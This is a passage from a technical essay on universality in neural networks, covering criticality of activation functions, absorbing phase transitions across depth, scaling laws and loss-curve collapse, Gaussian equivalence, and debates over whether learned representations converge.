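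In wide networks, the seed stops mattering, and after the first layer so does the shape of the weight distribution. The architecture still matters. For example, if two inputs have equal size and zero correlation, a tanh network without biases keeps the correlation at zero in every layer because positive and negative values cancel. A ReLU network raises it to 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer, then to 0.49 and 0.60 after the next two. Wide networks with different seeds therefore produce nearly the same correlation if they share an activation function, but ReLU and tanh networks produce different ones.

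### Two classes of activation function

The size of the response to a single input, K(x, x), shows how a choice of activation function can put networks in different classes. Leave out the biases and write K for this size. ReLU sets half of a symmetric distribution to zero, so E[φ(u)²] = K/2 and

K′ = (C/2)K

With C = 2 the kernel stays constant from layer to layer. With C = 1.9 it is multiplied by 0.95 at each layer and falls to 0.6 per cent of its starting value after 100 layers. With C = 2.1 it grows about 130-fold over the same depth. C is therefore a relevant parameter that one has to tune, like a magnet's temperature.

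For tanh, the critical value is C = 1. When u is small, tanh²(u) is approximately u² − (2/3)u⁴, and a Gaussian variable of variance K has an average u⁴ of 3K². The recursion is then

K′ ≈ K − 2K²

so 1/K increases by about 2 per layer, and K eventually decays as 1/(2ℓ), where ℓ is the number of layers. The table follows two inputs, one of which starts with a response ten times the size of the other's.

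| Layers passed | K, starting from 0.1 | K, starting from 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.0083 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00048 | 1.05 |

The tanh network gradually loses the difference between its starting values, as Wilson's two materials did. In a critical ReLU network, the ratio stays at ten at any depth, because every value of K is a fixed point, just as every variance was in the central limit theorem.

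Roberts and Yaida put tanh and the sine function in one universality class, and ReLU and other scale-invariant functions in another. At C = 1, the sine function gives K′ ≈ K − K², so K decays as 1/ℓ, compared with 1/(2ℓ) for tanh. Members of the class share the power of ℓ but not necessarily the amplitude, which is twice as large for sine. Roberts and Yaida also describe "half-stable" classes for SWISH and GELU, and find no critical setting for some other functions, including the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Class membership depends on how signals pass through a network with random weights, so two trained tanh networks may give different diagnoses.

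### Depth as time

A second approach treats depth as time and tracks the difference between two inputs from layer to layer. If two inputs produce identical activity in one layer, they do so in every later layer. Zero difference is therefore an absorbing state, which a system can enter but never leave. In an epidemic, the absorbing state is having no infected people left, and an absorbing phase transition separates conditions under which the infection dies out from those under which it persists.

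Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, define ρ as one minus the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs. When the weights are small, ρ shrinks to zero and the network eventually responds to all inputs alike. When they are large, even a tiny difference grows, and ρ settles at a positive value. Near the boundary, for very wide networks with biases and a smooth activation function such as tanh, the change per layer is approximately

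dρ/dℓ = aτρ − κρ²

where τ is the distance of √C from its critical value, and a and κ are constants that depend on the network. Above the boundary ρ settles at aτ/κ, which is proportional to τ. At the boundary it decays as 1/(κℓ). The exponents for the final value of ρ and for the depth over which it settles are both 1, the values in the mean-field theory of absorbing transitions.

Tamai and colleagues report that κ is about 0.23 for tanh and 0.25 for the error function (a similar S-shaped curve) at the critical points they consider. For ReLU they find a different power: ρ decays as 1/(κℓ)², with κ about 0.15. After 100 layers, two inputs that started out uncorrelated have a ρ of about 0.04 with tanh and 0.004 with ReLU. Letting a small fraction of each negative signal through a ReLU, a common modification, changes κ but not the power. A leak of 1 per cent lowers κ by 2 per cent, and a leak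 of about 27 per cent halves it.

A finite width n adds a term −(μ/n)ρ to the equation, where μ is another constant. Beyond a depth of about n/μ, this term dominates and ρ decays exponentially. For tanh, μ is about 0.66, so in a network 100 units wide ρ stops following the power law after roughly 150 layers. This is a crossover like the one in an easy-axis magnet, with 1/n in place of the anisotropy. Tamai and colleagues averaged over 10,000 random networks at each of several widths between 50 and 400. When they plotted nρ against ℓ/n, the curves for different widths coincided, as the equation predicts.

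Convolutional networks behave differently because their connections are local. Each unit takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer, and the network applies the same weights at every position. It holds several versions of the image, called channels. With infinitely many channels, the exponents are again those of mean-field theory, and at the critical point a disturbance to one pixel spreads diffusively, as √ℓ. With few channels, random fluctuations proportional to √ρ become important. In the theory of absorbing transitions, such noise is a relevant perturbation that moves the system into the directed percolation class, which also contains simple models of epidemics.

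| Untrained network | Class | β | ν | Factor by which ρ falls when depth grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, infinitely wide | mean-field | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Convolutional, infinitely many channels | mean-field | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Convolutional, one-dimensional input, 10 channels | directed percolation | 0.276 | 1.734 | 1.4 |
| Convolutional, two-dimensional input, 5 channels | directed percolation | 0.58 | 1.29 | 2.8 |

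Here β describes how the final value of ρ grows above the boundary, and ν describes how the depth needed to reach that value diverges. The last column follows from their ratio at the critical point. So the two architectures fall into different classes, but only when the number of channels is finite. The class depends on whether connections are local, how many dimensions the input has and whether fluctuations survive, all of which can be determined from the design without measuring an exponent. In this respect the result meets one of the conditions for universality in physics better than most comparisons between networks.

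The evidence for directed percolation is numerical and not yet decisive. Tamai and colleagues rescaled their curves for ρ using exponents from earlier work on directed percolation, and the curves roughly coincide. They also chose the critical weight size to make the curves coincide, which gave a √C of 1.408 in one dimension and 1.404 in two, compared with 1.396 in the infinite-channel limit. The one-dimensional curves still deviate visibly. The researchers attribute this to two signals almost never becoming exactly identical, which acts as a small disturbance near the critical point. A harder test would be to fit the exponents without assuming their values, or to locate the critical point by a separate method.

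The results for untrained networks have some bearing on training. For infinitely wide networks trained in small steps on a squared error, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another, stays fixed during training. Tamai and colleagues show that at the critical point the kernel's behaviour depends on κL, where L is the total depth. If κL is too small, the kernel is nearly the same for every pair of inputs and training is slow. If κL is too large, its value for any two different inputs is a third of its value for an input paired with itself. A training step on one X-ray then changes the output for every other X-ray by the same amount, and the network ends up giving nearly the same answer to all new images. A good choice of depth therefore depends on κ as well as the universality class, because κ differs between networks with the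 same exponents.

### Pruning as coarse-graining

Pruning removes parts of a network directly, so depth doesn't have to serve as scale. In iterative magnitude pruning, researchers train a network, delete the smallest weights, reset the rest to their values at or near the start of training, and train again. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, about 11 per cent are left after ten rounds. William Redman and co-authors proposed in 2021 that this procedure is a renormalization scheme, in which repeated pruning produces a flow in the space of network parameters. They found that these flows shared features among image networks whose pruned versions could be reused on other tasks.

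Unlike the kernel recursion, pruning applies to networks that have learned something. But a weight's size does not reliably indicate its relevance. In the X-ray example, if the pathway that detects the scanner's mark has small weights because the mark is rare in the training data, pruning may delete it without lowering the held-out score.

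## Universality derived or measured in learning curves

A network's average error on held-out data usually falls smoothly as its makers give it more weights, more examples or longer training. Over wide ranges the fall is close to a power law, and researchers call such regularities neural scaling laws. A common form for the loss L is

L(t, p) = L₀ + At^(−μ) + Bp^(−ν)

where p is the number of weights and t the number of training tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited network. If μ is 0.5, a hundred times as much data makes the second term ten times smaller. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that this form fits the loss curves of small transformers well if the size of the training steps stays constant.

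Power laws appear both in learning curves and at critical points, so learning curves are a natural place to look for universality in trained networks. But a power law can have many origins, and one of the simplest is a power law in the data.

### Patterns in the data as a scale

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, come closest to a renormalization-group theory of networks after training. They start from the kernel K(x, x′), which measures how similarly a very wide network responds to two inputs, and break it down into patterns, or modes. Each mode is a function φ_k(x) that satisfies

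∫ K(x, x′) φ_k(x′) p(x′) dx′ = λ_k φ_k(x)

where p(x′) is now the training distribution. The larger the eigenvalue λ_k, the more easily the network produces that pattern. For X-rays, the first modes might follow the overall brightness of the image and later ones ever finer texture. The target y(x), which is the function the network should learn, is a sum of the same modes with coefficients y_k. Peraza Coppola and colleagues assume that both lists follow power laws:

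λ_k ∝ k^(−1−α) and y_k² ∝ k^(−1−β)

If β is large, most of the target lies in the first few modes.

The network trains on P examples with a squared error, a penalty on large weights and random noise of strength κ, until its statistics stop changing. Two pulls then act on f_k, the coefficient of mode k in the network's output. One pulls it towards zero with strength 1/λ_k, and the other pulls it towards y_k with strength P/κ. They balance when f_k/λ_k = (P/κ)(y_k − f_k), so the fraction of the mode that the network learns, on average, is

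f_k/y_k = λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P)

The network learns a mode almost completely if λ_k is much larger than κ/P, and hardly at all if it is much smaller. (One sentence in the paper has these two cases the wrong way round, but the formula and the rest of the argument are consistent.) The two quantities are equal at the mode

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

With α = 1 and κ = 1, this cut-off is at mode 10 for 100 examples and at mode 100 for 10,000.

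| Mode k | Fraction learned, P = 100 | Fraction learned, P = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

The fraction depends only on k/k_P, so more data slides the same curve towards higher modes. The squared error from what the network has not yet learned is then proportional to k_P^(−β), or

(P/κ)^(−β/(1+α))

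provided that β is between 0 and 2(1 + α). With α = β = 1, a hundred times as many examples reduce it tenfold. Random fluctuations in the trained network's output add a second part to the loss, proportional to (P/κ)^(−α/(1+α)).

This derivation gives a scaling law whose exponents contain α and β, which someone has to measure first. In Wilson's simplified calculation for magnets, by contrast, the exponent 0.6 came from the dimension of space and the symmetry of the magnet.

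### Why more data can make networks more alike

The modes do not affect one another in the theory so far, so removing some of them leaves the others unchanged. Real networks have a finite width, and many use a loss other than the squared error. Both add interactions between the modes. Peraza Coppola and colleagues study the case of an extra term proportional to the average of (f(x) − y(x))⁴, where f(x) is the network's output. Under assumptions about the modes that they check numerically, this becomes

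PU [Σ (f_k − y_k)²]²

where U is the strength of the interaction. The term resembles UM⁴ in Landau's energy, except that every mode here interacts equally with every other, however far apart they are in the list.

To coarse-grain, the researchers remove modes from the end of the list, where the eigenvalues are smallest and the network has learned almost nothing. They then relabel the remaining modes so that the last one has the number the last mode had before the removal. They continue until they reach k_P, below which the data largely determine the output.

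In an ordinary theory of a magnet, an interaction close to a fixed point grows or shrinks at one definite rate. Here the rate for the interaction U depends on which of its effects one calculates. When the list becomes shorter by a factor ℓ, some effects that involve two separate modes scale as ℓ^(2β), while others that involve the fluctuations of a single mode scale only as ℓ^(2β−1). Peraza Coppola and colleagues call the range from 2β − 1 to 2β a scaling interval. If β is above ½, the whole interval is positive and the interaction is relevant in every respect, whereas if β is negative, the whole interval is negative and the interaction is irrelevant.

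A relevant interaction drives different networks apart as coarse-graining proceeds, but more data means less coarse-graining. As P increases, k_P moves towards the end of the list, so fewer modes remain to be removed and U grows less. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more similar as their training sets grow, and both approach the theory with U = 0, a Gaussian fixed point. In a magnet, by contrast, differences in chemistry disappear because coarse-graining goes on for a long time.

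How fast this happens depends on the data. With α = 1 and β = 2, a hundred times as many examples reduce the effects of U on the loss, relative to the Gaussian loss, by a factor of 10 to 100. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the values in the researchers' simulations, the slowest correction falls only as P^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many examples. They warn that such corrections may be significant for any realistic training set size.

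In the simulations, the theory predicted the average error in each mode better than either the Gaussian theory or a first-order correction to it. The largest discrepancies were around k_P, where modes are half learned. In a second test, the researchers cut the number of examples from 1,000 to 500 and used the flow equations to choose new values of κ and U. The error in each shared mode, suitably normalised, stayed the same. They acknowledge that the test is somewhat artificial because it relies on strong regularisation, where noise and the penalty on large weights restrain the network heavily.

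When β is negative, the higher modes carry most of the target and the Gaussian fixed point becomes unstable. More data then no longer guarantees that the Gaussian exponents will be right. Peraza Coppola and colleagues point out that this fits a result by Blake Bordelon and co-authors, who found that when two-layer linear networks learned new features on targets of this kind, the exponent with which the loss falls over training time changed.

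The theory also lacks a fixed point with a nonzero interaction, like the one at u = 1/9 in Wilson's calculation. Its flow equations depend explicitly on how far coarse-graining has gone, so the flow cannot settle at such a point in the usual way. The theory also uses an approximation in which training and test error are identical, so it cannot describe a network that has memorised its training examples but does badly on new ones.

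For data and targets with given positive values of α and β, networks at large P share a set of exponents for the average loss. The exponents are the same across different strengths of a weak interaction, whether it comes from the width or the loss function. A different architecture can change the kernel and therefore α. A strength of the theory is that researchers can estimate α and β from the kernel and a set of labelled examples before training any network, much as physicists can establish a magnet's symmetry in advance.

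### When means and covariances are enough

The central limit theorem offers another route to universality in learning. Suppose that the first layer of a two-layer network has random weights F, which stay fixed, and that training changes only the output weights. The hidden units then compute fixed features σ(F·x) of the input x, where σ is the activation function. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that in the limit of large networks the training and test errors stay the same if these features are replaced by

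b = μ₀ + μ₁F·x + μ₂z

Here z is independent Gaussian noise. The three constants are averages over a standard normal variable g:

μ₀ = E[σ(g)], μ₁ = E[gσ(g)], μ₂² = E[σ(g)²] − μ₀² − μ₁²

The errors depend on the activation function only through three constants, which are 0, 0.606 and 0.166 for tanh, and 0.399, 0.5 and 0.301 for ReLU. The proof covers only odd functions such as tanh, but Hu and Lu's simulations with ReLU, 200 input dimensions and 600 examples also agreed closely with the replacement.

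The reason is that the network's output adds up many weakly dependent features, so only their means and covariances matter. Theorists call this Gaussian equivalence, and it is a real case of agreement that arises because details drop out. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a target that depends on a single direction in the input, a smooth convex loss, and an input dimension that grows in proportion to the numbers of features and examples. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) extends the result to several layers of random weights.

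The replacement features are linear in x, so such a network can learn only the linear part of its target. The rest of the target acts as noise.

The squared error has a special place in these results. For fixed output weights θ and features φ,

E(y − θ·φ)² = E(y²) − 2θ·E(yφ) + θ·E(φφᵀ)θ

so the distribution of the features enters only through averages of single quantities and of products of two. The proportion of patients whom a model misdiagnoses is different, because it depends on the whole distribution of the score θ·φ.

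Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, show that the equivalence can fail when the numbers of features and examples grow as the square of the number of inputs, which is enough for the network to learn quadratic parts of its target. One target depends on the input only through a single direction u·x, and the other is a random polynomial in all the inputs. The Gaussian replacement is the same for both, so it predicts the same errors. With 50 inputs and 1,250 examples, the prediction was right for the random polynomial under every loss they tried. For the single direction, it was right only when the training and test losses were both squared errors. It failed when they trained with the hinge loss, a common choice for classification, or tested by counting wrong labels.

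The theory fails because the fitted score keeps a non-Gaussian part. In a simple case this part is proportional to (G² − 1)/√2, where G = u·x is a standard normal variable. This expression has mean 0 and variance 1 but is positive for only 32 per cent of inputs, whereas a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance is positive for half. A test based on the sign of the score will therefore give different results for the two. Wen and colleagues correct the theory by keeping u·x as it is and replacing only the remainder with Gaussian variables. The inputs are Gaussian throughout, so the failure comes from the target and the loss.

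Gaussian universality can also break down because of the data. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear model to 50 examples with 30 inputs, each with a two-humped distribution. Under the squared loss, Gaussian data with the same means and covariances gave the right test error, even though the model's scores were not Gaussian. When the loss also included some absolute error, the Gaussian prediction no longer matched. Their general theory rests partly on an unproved extension of a known theorem. For data that fall into clusters, *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) concludes that the structure of the data matters less than its correlation with the task.

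Most networks in use also train their first layer. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) proves that Gaussian equivalence survives any fixed number of small training steps, during which the weights stay close to their random starting values. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) reports that a single large step can destroy it. The step adds a few strong patterns to the features, and with two of these patterns the network can learn quadratic parts of the target that it could not learn before. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) describes the equivalence as breaking progressively and finds that a second step can add further directions. The theorem is therefore most reliable for networks that have learned little about their inputs.

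That may be too pessimistic in practice. Wen and colleagues cite many numerical studies in which Gaussian models gave remarkably accurate predictions for real data and for features from trained networks. But no theorem yet covers all these successes, so they have to be checked case by case.

### Loss curves that collapse

Qiu and colleagues looked for universality in the whole course of training. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million weights to predict either the next move in chess games or the next piece of small computer-generated images. They also trained simpler networks on an artificial regression task. Each model trained for a length t*(p) chosen to give the lowest loss for the computation spent. They then rescaled each loss curve to

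ℓ(x) = [L(xt*, p) − L₀] / [L(t*, p) − L₀]

where x is the fraction of training completed. Within each task, the curves for different sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another.

The formula makes every curve equal 1 at x = 1, but nothing forces the curves to agree earlier. They agreed even more closely when the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, fell to zero by the end of training. For up to the last half of training, the curves differed less between model sizes than between seeds at a single size. This is partly because each curve is divided by the final loss of the same run, which cancels some of that run's random variation.

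For a constant learning rate, the scaling law at the start of this section explains the collapse. Computation is proportional to tp, and for a fixed amount of it the loss is lowest when μAt^(−μ) = νBp^(−ν). The data term and the size term then stay in the same ratio, r = ν/μ, at the end of training for every size of model. Dividing by the final loss removes p altogether:

ℓ(x) = (rx^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

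With μ = ν = ½, for example, every model has 1.5 times its final reducible loss a quarter of the way through training.

Suppose instead that the training length grows as p^1.2 when it should grow as p. A model eight times the reference size then has 1.45 times its final reducible loss at the same stage, a shift of more than 3 per cent. Yet that final loss is only about 0.5 per cent higher than the lowest possible for the same computation. The collapse is therefore a sensitive test of whether a team has scaled its training well. Qiu and colleagues saw it fail in this way when they raised the exponent for chess from 1.02 to 1.2. It also failed when they used the same learning rate for every width instead of adjusting it by an established rule.

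This explanation needs two power laws and a training length that keeps them in balance. It involves no coarse-graining or fixed point. Each learning rate schedule has its own shared curve, and Qiu and colleagues use a separate model of training noise to explain the different shapes that arise when the learning rate changes.

Larger language models behave similarly under stricter conditions. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning curves collapsed onto a shared curve in a family of models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. This required every size to have the same number of training tokens per weight, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same fraction of training over which the optimiser in effect averages its past updates. The Llama-2 models do not match in these respects, and their published curves do not collapse. In one of the researchers'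 own runs, a departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the raw loss began to rise.

The need to match such ratios recalls the principle of corresponding states. The fluids Guggenheim studied followed that principle, although no one knew which of their details could be ignored. Similarly, the collapse predicts the learning curve of the next model in a family if its developers keep the ratios fixed, but it is still largely unknown which details of the models can be ignored.

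Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ABRA*, tested a different kind of data and objective by training diffusion models with 60 million to 2 billion weights to produce images from text. The rescaled curves again overlapped, and after the first 15 per cent of training the differences between sizes were no larger than the noise between seeds. The researchers could establish this only for the three smallest models, with up to 250 million weights, because they had not run the larger ones with several seeds. They also left the smallest model out of their scaling-law fits because it was an outlier.

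A collapse also occurred for images, but with a different best ratio of data to weights. Language models make the best use of computation at about 20 tokens per weight, whereas these image models needed about 200 image tokens per weight.

### Data as an input, average loss as an output

These results differ in what they hold fixed and what they allow to vary.

| Result | What agrees | Across which variations | For which data |
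|---|---|---|---|
| Peraza Coppola and colleagues | exponents of the average loss at large P | strength of a weak interaction | power-law kernel and target, with α and β given |
| Hu and Lu | average training and test error | activation functions with the same three constants | Gaussian inputs, target along one direction |
| Qiu and colleagues | shape of the loss curve | model size and seed | one task at a time: chess, generated images or artificial regression |
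| Bergsma and colleagues | shape of the loss curve | model size, with three settings matched | one mixture of text at a time |
| Chickering and colleagues | shape of the loss curve | three model sizes and four seeds each | captioned images from the web |

None of them varies the data while keeping the prediction fixed. Chickering and colleagues note that researchers generally think the slope of a scaling law depends more on the data than on the architecture. They also made a simple change to the data by training on images of different resolutions, and the best number of tokens per weight rose from about 165 for images 256 pixels wide to about 247 for images 768 pixels wide.

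In the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, the data affect the modes as well as the values of α and β, because the training distribution p(x) appears in the equation that defines the modes. X-rays at a second hospital have a different distribution, so the modes change, and a target that lay mostly in the first few modes may be spread over many. A researcher would have to work out the new modes and exponents from the second hospital's images. Even then, the learned-fraction formula would describe a network trained at the second hospital, so it would not give the error of the first hospital's network on the second hospital's patients.

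The average loss also hides much of what a model does. Suppose that children make up one per cent of the held-out X-rays and that a model misreads 5 per cent of all images, whatever the patient's age. If its error rate on children doubled, the overall rate would rise only to 5.05 per cent. That change could easily be smaller than the variation between seeds, so two models could follow the same loss curve even if one was twice as likely as the other to misread a child's X-ray.

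Other measures of quality need not follow the loss, even on familiar data. Chickering and colleagues found that two standard scores for generated images were best when the training set grew much faster than the model, while two others were best when the model grew faster. For a given amount of computation, a simple classifier that recognised objects from the models' internal activations did best when the models were trained on far fewer tokens per weight than was best for the loss.

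## How far learned representations converge

Two networks can have the same loss on the same data and still represent their inputs quite differently. To test for this, researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare the activations in a layer of each. The result depends heavily on the method of comparison, and most of the recent dispute about convergence is about how to measure it.

### Two measures of similarity

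Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all pairs of inputs at once. For each network, make a table K whose entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their activation vectors, and subtract averages so that every row and column sums to zero. Then

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √[Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²]

where the sums run over all pairs. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly does not change the score. The largest entries dominate the sums, so CKA mainly reflects global geometry.

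Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in two networks, averaged over all inputs. It does not measure how far away those neighbours are.

A small invented example shows how far the two measures can differ. Each model places six X-rays along a line, though real representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

| X-ray | Model A | Model B | Model C |
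|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| c | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| d | 11 | 21 | 14 |
| e | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| f | 21 | 11 | 21 |

With k = 1, the nearest neighbours in both A and B are a and b, c and d, and e and f, so the overlap is 6/6, or 1. On a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the positions, which is only 0.25 for A and B because B has moved the pairs around. Model C keeps the order of A and has a CKA of 0.84 with it. But in C, b and c are nearest neighbours, as are d and e. Only a and f keep the neighbour they had in A, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Chance alone would give 0.2, since each X-ray has five possible neighbours. For n inputs, the chance level is k/(n − 1).

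### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

According to the Platonic hypothesis of Huh and co-authors, networks grow more alike as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. For their best-known evidence, they gave pictures to image networks and the matching captions to language models, and found that neighbour overlap increased with the ability of the language model. With CKA they saw only a "very weak trend", as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

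Huh and co-authors suggested three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. A network that only has to detect pneumonia can represent a chest X-ray in many ways, most of which ignore the heart. If it also has to measure the heart, estimate the patient's age and find fractures, fewer representations will work, so two such networks are more likely to learn similar ones. The second is capacity. A larger network is more likely to be able to form a representation close to the best one for its task, so two large networks may both come close to it, while two small ones fall short in different ways. The third is that training tends to find simple solutions among those that fit the data, a bias they expect to grow stronger as networks get larger.

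The argument from tasks says more about what information a representation must contain than about how far apart it places the inputs, because a later layer can undo any stretching that an earlier one introduces. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs had a CKA (a measure of similarity between representations) within 0.01 of 1 at any training set size, and neither did any of 500 pairs with unlimited data. With a penalty on large weights, or with small initial weights, runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples onwards. So in this network, whether the distances converge depends on the training procedure, and more data alone is not enough. Larger networks may depend on the procedure less.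 In image networks trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without the penalty, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted.

### Similarity that arises by chance

A raw score means little until one knows what unrelated representations would score. For neighbour overlap with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, chance gives 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for any network. For CKA it depends on the networks. If one pairs the inputs at random, the expected value is

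√(D_A D_B) / (n − 1)

D is the effective dimension of a representation. It equals the number of directions if the activations vary equally in each, and is smaller if a few directions dominate. With 1,024 inputs, two representations with D = 50 have an expected CKA of about 0.05, and two with D = 400 have an expected CKA of about 0.39. Wider networks can therefore look more alike just because their representations have a higher effective dimension.

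Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify this effect and another that comes from depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, because nobody knows in advance which layers correspond. With two 12-layer networks there are 144 chances of a lucky match, and with two 40-layer networks there are 1,600.

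To correct for both effects, they shuffle the captions so that images and captions no longer match, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the score τ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. They then convert the unshuffled score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. A raw CKA of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1 and 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

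Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 captioned images as Huh and co-authors had done. Calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, and that of Procrustes distance, another global measure, from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs but still uses their distances showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that networks come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, because models with the same global geometry would also have the same neighbours.

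### Does global similarity grow with scale?

Calibrating the maximum similarity score is a sound way to test whether any pair of layers matches better than chance, but Shi and colleagues argue that it can mislead about how similarity changes with size. The layers with the largest effective dimension produce the highest scores in shuffled data, so they set the threshold τ even if quite different layers match in the real data.

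Suppose a small language model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20. A larger one has a raw score of 0.60, but one of its layers has a very high dimension, which raises the threshold to 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.375 for the small model and 0.27 for the larger one, so similarity seems to fall as the model grows. However, the layers that actually match may have a chance level well below 0.45.

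They checked this on four families of language models. Each trend in the table is the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over the image networks. A value of 1 means that CKA rises with every increase in model size.

| Family | Trend of raw CKA | Trend after calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

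In Pythia, the raw score grows about four times as fast as the threshold, and the trend remains after calibration. In the other three families, the largest chance level grows at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, calibration no longer changed the direction of the trend in any family.

Global convergence therefore remains possible but unproven. The researchers had only three model sizes each from LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend, and the larger models in these families are also deeper and wider. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction when they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88.

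The treatment of a few extreme activations can matter as much as calibration, and can reverse the trend even in neighbour overlap, which survives calibration. Huh and co-authors had clipped these activations before comparing models. With clipping, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size at the middle layers of BLOOMZ. Without it, both fell, with trends of −1.00 and −0.92.

### Trees and distances

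*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison between CKA and neighbour overlap changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and uses only which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores numerical distances and compares the two representations' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. Across the same 204 pairs of models, the calibrated overlap between trees rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, so the paper concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

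The six X-rays show a weakness in this argument. Model A's tree runs a–b–c–d–e–f, and Model B's runs a–b–e–f–c–d. The trees share three of their five links although their global arrangements differ, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Models that agree on nearest neighbours therefore share much of their trees. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by the trees of image and language models. In nearly all pairs of models, there were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that their number increases with model size.

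The experiments of You and colleagues on distances are more informative. They put each model's distances on a common scale and gave every shared link a weight of

exp(−|ln(d_A/d_B)|/T)

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models and T is a tolerance. With T = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent counts for 0.39. With T = 0.01 it counts for almost nothing. The average neighbour score fell to 39 per cent of its unweighted value at the first tolerance and to 6 per cent at the second. Some fall was inevitable, because the weights can only reduce the score. But the increase with model size also flattened as the tolerance tightened, which the weights did not guarantee. The figures suggest that the distances between shared neighbours typically differ by something like 10 to 20 per cent. That sounds like fairly good agreement, but in spaces with many dimensions most distances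 are similar anyway.

### Agreement at finer scales

When k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, is fixed, neighbour overlap becomes a finer test as the test set grows. Among 256 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a spaniel may be other animals, whereas among 16,384 they may all be dogs on grass. Koepke and co-authors found that the overlap between image and language models falls sharply on large test sets, and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the test becoming finer, because the overlap stays nearly constant if k grows in proportion to the test set.

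Their measurements also show how the collapse depends on what the two models share. The table converts their reported rates into the factor by which overlap changes when the test set grows tenfold, with k fixed at 10.

| Pair of models | Factor |
|---|---|
| Two training runs of one language model, with different seeds | 0.98 |
| Two image networks | 0.62 |
| An image network and a language model | 0.27 |
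| Chance | 0.10 |

Two runs of the same program still agree on very fine distinctions. Models that share only the subject matter of their pictures and captions lose most of their overlap, which falls from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The lower figure is still about fourteen times chance, compared with about twice chance on the small set, so these models share some fine structure. Shared causes would produce this ordering, in which the models with the most in common agree on the finest distinctions. The evidence is limited to 4 pairs of runs, 10 pairs of image networks and 15 mixed pairs.

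### Why neighbours could agree when distances do not

Bangachev and colleagues propose that a representation is approximately a sum of vectors for an object's attributes. A picture of a fire engine might combine "red", "vehicle" and "emergency". Which attributes apply is a fact about the object and therefore the same for every model, but the weight that each attribute receives depends on the model's architecture and training. If different attributes have nearly perpendicular vectors, the inner product of two representations is approximately

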